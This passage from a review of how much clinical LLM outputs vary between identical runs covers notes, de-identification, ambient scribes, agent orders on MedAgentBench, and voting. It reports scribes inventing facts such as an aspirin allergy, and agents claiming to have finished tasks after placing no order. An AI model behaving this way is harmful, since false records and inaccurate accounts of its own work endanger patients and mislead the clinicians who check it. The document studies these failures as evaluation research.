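Carandang, Araña and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs reliable?*, ran a much larger test. They gave 12 models the transcripts of 112 role-played consultations and generated ten notes from each transcript, with the temperature at zero. They then calculated how many pairs of notes were identical, how similar the notes were in meaning, and how similar they were to a reference note written by an expert. For both kinds of similarity they used BERTScore, the program that Buskila used on answers to health questions. The table gives the median across consultations for seven of the models:

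| Model | Identical pairs of notes | Similarity between runs | Similarity to the expert's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 100% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 80% | 100% | 85.9% |
| Mistral Small | 62% | 100% | 85.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 96.9% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 97.5% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 97.4% | 87.3% |

Llama 3.2-1B produced the same note every time it was run on the same consultation, but its notes were the least similar to the expert's of all 12 models. GPT-4o mini's notes were the most similar, although in at least half of the consultations no two of its ten notes were identical. A hospital that chose a model for exact repeatability could easily have ended up with the worst notes by this measure.

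Carandang and colleagues conclude that all the models were stable, because every median similarity between runs was above 96%. But BERTScore averages over all the words in a note, so a missing fact may barely lower it. Deleting a four-word allergy line from a 400-word note removes 1% of the words, so it can lower the score by only about one percentage point. Two runs can therefore score 97% even when several such lines appear in only one of them.

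Another problem is that the expert notes used for comparison may not match their transcripts. Both come from a public collection called ACI-Bench. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an audit of 45 of these notes against their transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 7.1. In a second collection that the researchers checked, missing facts were the most common discrepancy. A model could therefore lose points for recording a fact the expert had left out.

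The researchers recommend Llama 3.1-70B and Mistral Small, partly because a hospital can run them on its own computers and keep patient data private. Privacy is a good reason to choose these models, but the evidence that they write dependable notes is weaker, because nobody checked which facts appeared in all ten runs.

### Similar averages, different checklists

In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5.5 the records of 80 real patients awaiting knee replacement at two hospitals in China. The model was meant to help doctors prepare to discuss costs. For example, an anaemic patient may need treatment or a transfusion that adds to the bill. For 24 of the patients, the researchers repeated the whole process three times, using a new conversation for each run.

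In the first task, the model marked 17 features, such as high blood pressure or previous knee surgery, as present or absent in each record, giving 408 classifications per run. The overall score (F1, which combines missed features and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1) was 0.893, 0.896 and 0.904 in the three runs. Any two runs agreed on 95.1% to 96.6% of the classifications. Across all three, 24 of the 408 (about 6%) changed at least once, an average of one per patient. High agreement was easier to reach because most features were absent from most records.

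In the second task, the model wrote a checklist of points for the doctor to raise. An expert panel had already agreed on 180 necessary points for these 24 patients. The three runs covered almost the same number of them (149, 151 and 150), but the points covered differed from run to run. Only 126 points appeared in all three checklists, while 45 appeared in one or two and nine appeared in none.

The omissions were partly due to chance. Each run covered about 83% of the points. If the model had always left out the same points, 83% would have appeared in all three checklists. If it had left out points entirely at random, about 58% would have (0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83). The actual figure was 70%, roughly halfway between. Some points were consistently hard for the model, and a better prompt might recover those. The model left out others only in some runs, so a developer who studied one set of checklists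 would not have seen many of those omissions.

Potentially harmful statements also appeared in some runs and not others. In one case from the full set of 80, the model wrote that additional costs were unlikely, although the patient had a severely deformed knee. In the three repeated runs, three, four and three patients had at least one statement of this kind, and the safety classification changed between runs for three of the 24 patients. If the classification records only whether a patient's checklist had such a statement, these counts imply that five patients had one in at least one run and only two of them had one in every run, so a check of any single run would have missed at least one of the five.

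The study has limits as a guide to clinical notes. It concerned a checklist of costs rather than a note, and the researchers did not choose the 24 patients at random. They also used the public ChatGPT website, which did not show the temperature or exact model version. The first run took place between 20 and 28 May and the others on 30 and 31 May, so an unannounced update could have contributed to the differences. Even so, the study is the clearest evidence here that a fairly recent model can leave out different facts from run to run while its average stays the same.

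Classifications probably change most where the record is unclear. In *The Transformative Potential of Large Language Models in Mining Electronic Health Records*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read each patient report ten times and recorded which other illnesses the patient had. GPT-4 gave the same full set of answers on all ten readings for 73.6% of reports, and GPT-3.5 did so for 59.2%. One report described an "active smoker" who had quit a month earlier. GPT-3.5 classed this patient as a smoker on six of the ten readings. For the same patient, GPT-4 recorded chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting lung condition, on five of the ten.

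Both models are old, but the example shows how variation can build up when one model reads what another has written. A vague sentence in a saved note may do no harm if the doctor reading it can ask the patient, but a program that turns the note into a list of diagnoses has to pick one interpretation, which may then enter the record as fact.

### Removing identifying details from notes

Before hospitals share notes for research, they have to remove names, dates and other details that could identify a patient. Missing a name exposes the patient, and removing too much can delete a dose or test result that researchers need.

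*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* tested the removal of identifying details from notes at a children's cancer service in Texas. Its five repeated trials used ten notes containing 1,758 such details. Working in a single pass, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced almost constant results, with an F1 score between 0.905 and 0.910 and about 98.1% of the identifying details removed. About 33 details remained each time, but the totals don't show whether they were the same 33.

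A two-step method varied much more, with F1 scores ranging from 0.890 to 0.942. Sonnet 4.6 first removed anything that might identify a patient, and Claude Opus 4.8 then restored ordinary medical text that Sonnet had removed by mistake. The runs differed mainly in how much medical content they left. Apparently unnecessary removals ranged from 116 to 327, while missed identifying details ranged only from 75 to 90.

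The best of the five two-step runs scored higher than any single-pass run, but the other four scored below the single-pass average. If a hospital had tried each method once, there was a one-in-five chance that the two-step method would look clearly better, even though it was less dependable.

The researchers set the temperature to zero for Sonnet 4.6, but Opus 4.8 does not accept a temperature setting, so random sampling may have added to the variation of the two-step method. The evidence does not support the paper's claim that the provider's computers caused all the variation.

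Asking a model to rewrite a whole document also causes variation. In a different two-pass method, the second pass produced a new version of the entire note. Over three runs on all 100 notes in the study, unnecessary removals ranged from 532 to 1,524. The second pass sometimes condensed the text or added commentary, but this stopped when the researchers made it return its changes in a fixed format instead. The same precaution makes sense for software that updates a patient's existing notes, since a model that returns only its changes can't rewrite the rest unnoticed.

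### Ambient scribes

An *ambient scribe* is a product that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the clinician then checks and signs. Playing it the same recording several times and comparing the notes would test its repeatability. A limited search found no study that did this with a commercial scribe. The closest study, by Kernberg and colleagues, used a general chatbot and accurate written transcripts.

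Several studies have measured errors in single notes. In 2026, Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. They used AI models to search the notes for errors, then used other model calls to reject every reported error that could defensibly be rejected. At least one error remained in 31.3% of notes. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible in the recording, but the note listed an aspirin allergy. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

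Since each product wrote only one note per consultation and template, the study can't show whether a second note would have contained the same errors. Some errors do seem systematic. One product left out the doctor's stated diagnosis in 22 consultations, with both of its note templates, and none of the errors in this group came from the other two products. A hospital could warn its doctors about a fault like that. The invented aspirin allergy may vary from run to run. If another run would have left the allergy line blank, a single test on that recording could easily have missed the danger.

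*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (2025) came close to testing each scribe twice on the same input. The researchers turned 11 real consultations into scripts, and two different medical residents read each script aloud to each of two scribes, so each scribe produced two notes per script. But the two readings differed in voice, speed and pronunciation, so differences between the notes could come from the readings rather than the software. In the FDA's terms, such a comparison tests reproducibility, not repeatability.

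A scribe's output can also vary at two stages, when it turns speech into text and when it writes the note. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a study of oral-history interviews, tested the first stage by transcribing four recordings again a week later with the same system. The results changed little on recordings that the system handled steadily and sometimes changed a great deal on the others. The recordings were not medical, and the researchers picked them to include known failures. Still, the results suggest that a test of scribes should include poor audio. Fox and colleagues found that the products often filled gaps in the audio with invented details, including the brand name of a chemotherapy drug given as a patient's name.

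Anyone who runs such a test also has to find the differences between notes, and automated checkers are worst at finding missing facts, the differences that matter most. Fox and colleagues found that models comparing a note with its transcript scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered facts from correct ones, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when facts were missing. Guessing would score 0.5. Models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but one version of this method still caught only about a quarter of the notes with an omission.

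The checker's instructions can affect the number of errors found more than the scribe does. The checking model confirmed 9.3% of a sample of possible errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Fox and colleagues ran their checkers only once, at temperature 1, so the checkers' run-to-run variability is unknown. Checking the same note several times, as Buskila did with an AI grader, would measure it.

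The tester must also decide whether a fact counts as present when it is in the wrong place. One run might put a penicillin allergy in the allergy list, and another might put it only in the account of a past illness. A doctor who looks only at the allergy list before prescribing would probably consider the allergy missing from the second note. Of 40 sampled omissions that the strict checkers had rejected, they had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

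Finally, Fox and colleagues saw no version number in any of the three products, so an update could go unnoticed and the runs should take place close together. Playing a ten-minute consultation ten times takes under two hours, which is little time for a hospital about to buy a scribe for all its doctors.

### When the output is an order

An order leads directly to a test, a referral or a dose of medicine, so a difference between runs can change a patient's care even if no one misreads a note. Bellibatlu and colleagues studied such differences using 50 tasks from the five groups in MedAgentBench in which an agent may have to write to the record. The tasks include recording a blood pressure, requesting a referral, and ordering magnesium if the latest test is recent and shows a low level.

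They tested two open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are small enough for a hospital to run on its own hardware. Each model attempted every task five times at a temperature of 0.05, which is close to greedy decoding, and five times at 0.7. That made 1,000 runs. The researchers called any difference between runs in the set of orders, including the server address to which the agent sent them, *order-set divergence*. The table counts tasks, except in the row for pairwise disagreement:

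| | Qwen3-4B, 0.05 | Qwen3-4B, 0.7 | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.05 | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order on at least one run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Pairwise disagreement | 8% | 29% | 33% | 78% |
| An order on some runs but not others | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Orders sent to different addresses | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Different clinical content | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
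| Orders differed, pass/fail result did not | 3 | 10 | 3 | 22 |

The last column shows the most extreme variation. On 26 tasks, Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0.7 placed an order on some runs and none on others. For some tasks, such as the magnesium one, placing no order can be correct, so the count includes unnecessary orders as well as missing ones. Because the inputs were identical and the right answer did not change, at least one run of each task was wrong. Missing orders were also easy to overlook, because the agent reported that it had finished in 61 of the 72 runs without an order on these tasks.

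On 28 tasks the clinical content changed between runs. The code for the test or procedure differed on 23 tasks, a recorded value on 18, the medicine on five and the dose on three, with some tasks differing in more than one of these. In one task, the agent had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. One run entered "118/77" under the code for the upper number, another entered 118 under the code for the lower number, and a third entered 77 under the code for the lower number. A doctor who opened the record after the second run would have seen a dangerously high lower number for a patient whose blood pressure was normal.

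To check whether sending an order to the wrong address mattered, the researchers sent the same referral to both addresses on the benchmark's record server. The server created the referral at the correct address and rejected it at the wrong one. During the benchmark, however, MedAgentBench doesn't pass orders on to the server, so the agent gets a success message for any order in a readable format. An agent that had received the real error message might have corrected the address and tried again. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks return the reply a real system would give.

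### What the pass/fail result missed

Across all four combinations of model and temperature, 38 tasks had orders that changed between runs but the same benchmark result every time. All five runs failed on 36 of these tasks and passed on the other two, where the orders differed only in the label beside an identical code.

This makes the finding less alarming. The benchmark's scores hid differences in how agents failed, but it did not pass agents that ordered different treatments for the same patient. In three tasks, for example, it failed all five of Qwen3-4B's runs, although four sent a correctly formatted referral and the other made a formatting error and repeated it when it tried again.

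Higher temperature led to more variation in both models, but Llama-3.1-8B's jump from 11 inconsistent tasks to 43 overstates the effect. At 0.7 it placed orders on 22 more tasks, and most of the newly inconsistent tasks were ones where it had placed no order at the lower temperature. Of the 20 tasks where it placed orders at both temperatures, ten became inconsistent at 0.7 and none became consistent. The tasks within a group are also very similar, and all of Qwen3-4B's increase came from referrals, where inconsistent tasks rose from three of ten to all ten. The study is good evidence that orders can change between identical runs, but its percentages are weak evidence of how often this would happen with other tasks.

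To fit the models on one ordinary graphics card, the researchers had compressed them to four bits per stored number, which can make a model less capable. To check whether compression caused the variation, they repeated the test of Qwen3-4B at temperature 0.7 with eight bits. Output still varied on the same ten tasks. Orders no longer went to different addresses, but the number of tasks with missing orders rose from four to all ten, and clinical content now differed on three. A hospital would probably find these failures harder to detect than the earlier ones.

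### The effect of a busy server

Bellibatlu and colleagues also measured how much variation came from the server. They gave both models three short clinical prompts, with and without a fixed seed, and ran each of the 12 combinations 20 times with greedy decoding. One prompt asked for a choice of treatment, one for the most urgent action for a patient who was getting worse, and one for a laboratory value from a note. When the server handled one request at a time, all 20 replies were identical in every combination.

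The researchers then repeated the test while the server was processing one to three other requests. In four of the 12 combinations, two for each model, the replies were no longer all the same, even though the seed was fixed. This is expected of a server without batch invariance.

The effect was small. No combination produced more than three different texts in 20 replies. For the urgent patient, all three texts recommended the same action but differed in wording and in the suspected type of shock. The laboratory value never changed. Still, the test shows that a hospital can't assume an agent tested on a quiet server will behave identically on a busy one. The researchers did not repeat the ordering tasks on a busy server, so the test doesn't show whether other users' requests can change an order.

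Replies to the laboratory prompt also varied little with sampling on. One model gave the same reply all 20 times, and the other gave three different replies. The two open-ended prompts produced between 14 and 20 different texts. A model's output can vary much less when a task has only one reasonable answer in one reasonable format, so designers of ordering systems could reduce variation by having the agent fill in fixed fields.

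### Stronger agents

The two models passed only 18% to 31% of their runs, depending on the temperature. They are far weaker than the agents a well-funded hospital could use in late 2026. They also worked with the original version of MedAgentBench, in which an agent has to write each web request itself. A second version gives agents ready-made tools for placing orders, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeded on 91% of that version's tasks. Such tools would probably prevent most of the misdirected orders, but they would do less to stop an agent from choosing the wrong code or deciding that no order was needed.

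No task in the study passed all five runs with clinical content that differed between runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues accept that they have shown only that weak agents fail inconsistently. A capable agent might place the same correct order every time, or it might vary on harder cases, such as when two antibiotics are acceptable but only one suits the rest of the patient's treatment.

Most of the evidence on stronger agents concerns scores. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite two other clinical benchmarks that repeat each task, but both compare only whether the runs succeeded, not what the agent ordered. One of them, FHIR-AgentEval, runs every task three times and carries out the agent's orders on a resettable test server. The ClinSeekAgent tests of GPT-5.6 Sol also compared complete answers, but the agent was answering clinical questions rather than placing orders.

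A test outside medicine found the same pattern as the knee-replacement study. In *Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding* (2026), an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol Max extracted technical details from 20 laboratory protocols for reading genetic material, three times each. The average scores over three runs were within 0.005 to 0.024 of the original scores, while results for individual protocols varied. A strong model's results on individual cases can evidently vary even when its average barely changes, but the test did not measure how often the model would change a prescription.

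Measuring how much a strong agent's orders vary between runs may not require new experiments. Benchmarks already save transcripts, so researchers who have run such an agent several times on ordering tasks could use them to calculate order-set divergence and missing orders.

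## Whether a stable answer is a safer answer

The argument that variability is a safety defect has four premises. Patients with the same symptoms should get the same care. A single test run can't show what an unstable system will do next time. Errors that come and go are hard to reproduce and investigate. And users can't learn when to trust a system whose mistakes follow no pattern. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes a full version of this argument, drawing on aviation and nuclear power, where critical software has to respond the same way every time. Each premise is at least partly true, but together they don't show that a stable system harms fewer patients.

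### Two models that score 90%

Suppose a hospital takes the two imaginary models that each scored 45 out of 50 and runs each one many times on 100 cases, where every case has one right and one wrong answer. Model A is right on every run for 90 cases and wrong on every run for the other ten. Model B is right on 90% of runs for every case, and its runs are independent.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
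| Average score | 90% | 90% |
| Cases where two runs disagree | 0 | 18 |
| Chance that a rerun contradicts a wrong answer | 0% | 90% |
| Share of answers that are right when two runs agree | 90% | 99% |

Rabanser and colleagues score consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over all cases, where p is the share of runs that succeed. Model A scores 1.00 and Model B scores 0.64, yet B does better in the last row of the table. Running A twice gains nothing, because it gives the same answer both times. A doctor who runs B twice and acts only when the answers match will be right in 99% of the cases where they act, though 18 cases in 100 will need another look.

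Suppose each case stands for 1,000 patients who each ask once. Both models give wrong advice to 10,000 people, but A's errors fall on everyone in ten groups, while B's fall on 100 patients in every group. If passengers with a sore calf are one of A's ten groups, A wrongly tells all 1,000 of them to rest, and B tells 100. If A's ten groups are instead people with colds whom it sends to a doctor needlessly, A is much the safer model. The accuracy and consistency scores are the same in both scenarios, so we can't tell from them which model is safer.

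The remedies differ too. Once the hospital knows A's ten groups, it can send those patients to a nurse instead, but it needs the correct answers to find them. B has no group to exclude, but taking the most common answer from several runs would correct most of its errors. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two kinds of error mathematically:

error = bias² + variance

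Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes between runs. A and B both have an average squared error of 0.10, but A's is all squared bias, while B's is 0.01 squared bias and 0.09 variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers of OpenAI's o4-mini to science questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs, and the bias stayed the same.

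### Like patients, different advice

It is hard to justify sending one passenger to a doctor and telling another to rest when both sent the same message about a sore calf. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of decisions on complaints, treats this as arbitrariness, meaning that a decision changes when nothing relevant has changed, and measures it separately from disparity, a systematic difference between groups. A perfectly stable model can still be unfair, for example by always recommending weaker pain relief for one group.

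Instability makes unfairness harder to detect. In *Instability Floors* (2026), Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues gave a clinical agent the same 16 invented cases ten times each, unchanged. Its action differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no written criteria. If an auditor changes only the patient's race and the action changes in 8% of cases, chance alone could explain it. *Do Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) therefore uses reruns of unchanged cases as its baseline.

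A result no higher than the baseline doesn't prove fairness either. Suppose an agent recommends an opioid on 50% of runs for white patients and 40% for otherwise identical Black patients. If we compared one run from each group, the actions would differ 50% of the time. Two runs from the same group would differ 49% of the time on average, so the ten-point gap in treatment adds only one point of disagreement. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that this excess is always the square of the gap (here 0.1² = 0.01). They recommend testing the direction of the changes instead. In this example, 30% of pairs give the opioid only to the white patient and 20% only to the Black patient.

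*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) disputes the premise that answers should be stable. It argues that when several people have a claim to something scarce, a lottery respects each claim by giving everyone a chance. That could apply to a hospital's last free bed, but advice to see a doctor about a possible clot isn't scarce in the same way. Run-to-run variation also differs from a planned lottery among people with equal claims, because it may send the sicker patient home.

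In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) argue that arbitrary decisions are a moral concern only in special circumstances, such as when many institutions use the same algorithm and it shuts out the same person everywhere. By that reasoning, Model A could be worse than Model B. A patient in one of A's ten groups would get the same wrong advice from every hospital that used A, whereas a patient who got wrong advice from one hospital using B would probably get the right advice from a second.

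### Testing, investigation and trust

One run can estimate a model's average accuracy well. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, GPT-3.5 answered between 201 and 208 of 335 questions correctly on each of five attempts, but between 21% and 33% of its answers changed from one attempt to the next. Its first attempt was therefore a good guide to its total score but not to whether it would repeat a particular answer.

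More capable models may not solve this problem soon. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a model that was always right would also be consistent, but current agents are far from always right. The researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of two sets of tasks. Even the newest models were only modestly consistent in whether they succeeded, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The tasks were customer service and general assistance, so the exact scores may not apply to medicine.

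Whether B's errors are harder to investigate than A's depends on the server. An investigator who reruns one of A's errors will see it again on the first rerun. One of B's errors comes back on only one run in ten, so the investigator would need 22 reruns for a 90% chance of seeing it. Most users of hosted models face this difficulty, but engineers can remove it by using a deterministic server and saving the seed, so that one rerun is enough for either model.

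To learn when to trust a stable model, users also need to know how its advice turned out. A nurse could learn that model A gives bad advice about sore calves only by finding out what happened to those patients. Without that feedback, repeated answers may create false trust. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Large Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) describes a hypothetical doctor whose assistant suggests a clot in the lungs however the doctor phrases the question. The doctor takes the consistency as a sign of confidence, but the patient has pneumonia. The danger is plausible, though Hariprasad did not test how doctors react.

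Rabanser and colleagues score consistency separately from predictability, which includes whether a model's stated confidence matches its results. An unstable model that reliably gave low confidence for its doubtful answers could deserve more trust than a stable one that gave the same confidence for every answer. They also argue that reliability matters more as an agent becomes more autonomous. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone.

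### When the error repeats

When a model gives the same wrong answer on every run, the error reaches every similar patient, and asking again doesn't expose it. In Harada's audit, for example, lowering the temperature mainly made GPT-4o mini repeat its unsafe advice more consistently.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well repeated runs expose errors. They asked models questions about science and trivia, then sampled 15 more answers to each. An error counted as self-consistent if all the answers meant the same thing. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely the meanings vary, scored 0.82 to 0.92 at separating errors that varied between runs from correct answers, where guessing would score 0.5. For self-consistent errors it scored 0.36 to 0.54. These low scores were almost inevitable, because the researchers had selected errors on which the runs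 agreed. The result still matters to a hospital that uses reruns as a safety check, because agreement between runs doesn't show that an answer is true, however many runs there are.

Larger models made fewer changeable errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. If that pattern holds in medicine, reruns will miss a growing share of the remaining errors. Hägele and colleagues found a similar shift towards consistent errors as models grew, but only on easy questions and not on the hardest ones. They also found that errors became less consistent the longer a model reasoned. A current model could therefore repeat the same mistakes about simple facts and still give changeable answers about complicated patients.

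A different model can sometimes catch an error that rerunning the same model misses. Of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, the larger Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. The two models came from different companies, though, and models that share more training data may share more errors.

### Variation as a sign of doubt

Another objection is that variation can be useful. If ten runs split evenly between a clot in the leg and a strained muscle, the case may be hard to judge, and a method that always returns one answer would hide this. A doctor who saw the split might examine the leg more carefully. But a patient normally gets only one reply, so it would be safer to express the doubt in a stable reply, such as "It is probably a strained muscle, but have a doctor examine it today."

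Run-to-run variation can also be a poor measure of how uncertain a case is. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* used 50 dilemmas in which both options were medically reasonable. In 24 of them, neither option had the support of more than 70% of the 25 physicians. How often the models changed their decisions was essentially unrelated to how much the physicians disagreed (the average correlation across models was −0.005). The dilemmas were conflicts between values, such as a patient's wishes and their safety, and variation may be more informative when the doubt is about facts.

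Stability has a drawback in such cases. A model that always favours the patient's wishes over safety gives everyone the same value judgement, although reasonable doctors would differ. The researchers warn that one widely used model could amplify its own values this way. Random variation would be a poor remedy, because each patient would still get only one judgement, chosen by chance. The reply could instead explain both options and include a question about what matters most to the patient.

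The objection that harmless rewording should not count is correct. The safety argument applies only to differences in the decision itself and to missing or altered facts that could change the decision, so a hospital has no safety reason to make every explanation identical.

### Whether consistency tracks accuracy

Whether more consistent models are more accurate is a different question from whether one model's consistent answers are more likely to be right. On the first, the evidence shows that a consistent model can be very inaccurate. Hariprasad gave five small models 600 medical questions, each phrased in five ways, at temperature zero. Gemma 2 was the most consistent across phrasings but the least accurate of the four models trained to follow instructions. These are the results for the 200 questions based on the US medical licensing exam:

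| Model | Average agreement across phrasings | Same answer to all five phrasings | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 89% | 63.5% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 41% | 45% |
| Llama 3.2 | 78% | 35% | 49% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 70% | 19.5% | 48% |

Gemma 2 gave the same answer to all five phrasings of 127 questions, but its most common answer was right on only 80 questions. It must therefore have repeated an incorrect or unusable answer on at least 47.

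The reverse ranking in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. The accuracy gap between Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 on these questions was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051), and a handful of models can't establish that consistency and accuracy are independent. *Stochastic Incompleteness* (Laxman, 2026) claims they are, based on eight models that each summarised one heart attack case 50 times. The correlation between accuracy and variability was −0.24, but with so few models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.6.

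A single model tends to be more accurate on questions it answers consistently. In *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, GPT-4 gave the same answer on all ten runs for 90% of the questions it answered correctly, but for only 25% of those it got wrong. How much to trust a repeated answer also depends on how hard the questions are. At those rates, if GPT-4 got 90% of questions right, about 97% of the answers it repeated on all ten runs would be correct, compared with about 78% if it got half right.

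Gürses and Ceylan (2026) counted stable and changeable errors separately. They gave 11 models 100 anatomy questions in Turkish three times, at least 12 hours apart, through the companies' own websites. Five of the models show how much the patterns differed:

| Model | Right on all three runs | Same wrong answer on all three runs | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 Thinking | 98 | 0 | 2 |
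| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91 | 1 | 8 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 85 | 9 | 6 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 29 | 9 | 62 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were correct on every run almost equally often. On the other questions, DeepSeek mostly repeated the same wrong answer, like Model A, while Claude mostly changed its answer between runs, like Model B. Across all 11 models, 958 of the 1,100 combinations of model and question produced the same answer three times. Of those answers, 918 (96%) were correct, and the other 40 were errors that a rerun would not have caught.

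At least one model repeated the same wrong answer on 23 of the 100 questions, and on 12 of these, two or more models did. This overlap is a reason not to rely too heavily on a second model. Faulty questions don't seem to explain the most widely shared errors. Two anatomists who had not written the questions independently chose the official answer to each of the seven that at least five models had missed on the first run.

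Much of ChatGPT-5's instability may have come from the length of the message. The researchers sent all 100 questions at once, and the model's accuracy fell from 84% on the first 25 to 29% on the last 25. Asking the questions separately might have given a very different result.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from testing different kinds of consistency. Hariprasad tested consistency across prompts, with sampling turned off, while Gürses and Ceylan tested consistency across runs. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. If it always picks the first option in a list, rephrasing the question may not change its answer. Greedy decoding can also hide a near-tie between two answers that sampling would reveal.

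The format of the questions also matters. In *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling for thalassemia*, a study of advice about an inherited blood disorder, consistency between sessions was 93% to 95% on questions with one correct option. On multiple-choice questions, it ranged from 72% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 84% for ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking. Easy tests produce few errors, which makes it hard to compare the accuracy of stable and changeable answers. The choice of measure matters too. Shyr and colleagues found no general link between consistency and accuracy, but they did not compare final answers.

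### What stability is necessary for

A hospital can't promise that its assistant will send passengers with a swollen calf to a doctor unless the assistant does so on practically every run. Otherwise, the assistant could pass a test and still give the wrong advice to the next patient with the same symptoms, and a good average score doesn't make up for that. The decision must be stable, and this matters most when nobody checks the reply before the patient acts on it.

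Stable answers don't show that a model is right, treats groups fairly, or will recognise the same illness described in different words. Checking these requires reference answers, comparisons between groups and reworded cases. Gürses and Ceylan therefore suggest two limits for educational tools. For low-stakes self-study, a model should be right on every run for at least 85% of questions and repeat the same wrong answer on no more than 5%. For higher-stakes use under human supervision, they suggest 90% and 1%. These numbers are their own judgement and come from anatomy teaching, where a wrong answer does less harm than in triage. But a separate limit on repeated errors would stop a hospital from approving a model for its consistency when it consistently makes the same mistakes.

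## Voting across runs and other ways to limit variation

Deterministic serving makes a run exactly repeatable, but it doesn't change how likely the model was to give a different answer. A developer who wants a more dependable decision can run the model several times and combine the answers. The developer can also give the model a smaller task and leave the decision to fixed rules or a clinician.

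### How a vote works

Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced *self-consistency*, the best-known way to combine runs. The software gives the model the same case several times with sampling on, so that each run can follow a different chain of reasoning, and returns the most common final answer. In a typical result from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Google's PaLM-540B answered 56.5% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly with one chain of reasoning and 74.4% with a vote across 40 chains. Voting is also possible on the newest hosted models, since it doesn't require control of the temperature.

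Suppose a case has two possible answers and the model runs five times. The right answer wins if at least three runs give it. If each run is right with probability p, the chance of that is

P(vote is right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| One run is right | Vote of 5 is right | Vote of 11 is right | Two single runs disagree | Two votes of 5 disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% | 18% | 2% |
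| 70% | 84% | 92% | 42% | 27% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% | 48% | 43% |
| 40% | 32% | 25% | 48% | 43% |
| 10% | 1% | under 0.1% | 18% | 2% |

Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to be the final one, so when that answer is wrong, adding runs makes the result wrong more often. The first and last rows become equally stable, although one is nearly always right and the other nearly always wrong. Voting also does little to reduce variation in close cases, where two five-run votes disagree almost as often as two single runs.

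Voting works better when the wrong answers differ from each other. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and six wrong answers have 10% each, the right one wins about 60% of five-run votes, with ties broken at random, and nearly all votes with many runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also makes this point, but it states that accuracy always improves with more runs, which can't be true when the most common answer is wrong.

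### Errors that the runs share

Runs with different seeds are independent draws from the same probabilities, which depend on the model's training and the message. If the model has learned to associate a strained muscle with calf pain in people who can still walk, most runs will favour a strain. If the passenger forgets to mention the flight, no run can take it into account.

A model's average accuracy therefore doesn't show how much voting will help. The two imaginary models both score 90%, but a vote of five would raise Model B, whose errors change between runs, to 99% and leave Model A, whose errors repeat, at 90%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting made small models' results worse on most hard science problems.

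Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested voting on 200 multiple-choice questions in radiology. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement if a doctor acted on them. The researchers called the choice of such an option a high-risk error. They compared greedy decoding with a vote for eight models, using 20 runs per question for six of them, five for DeepSeek-V3.2 and three for DeepSeek-R1:

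| Average of eight models, no reference material | Greedy decoding | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| High-risk errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Time per question | 42.0 seconds | 46.8 seconds |

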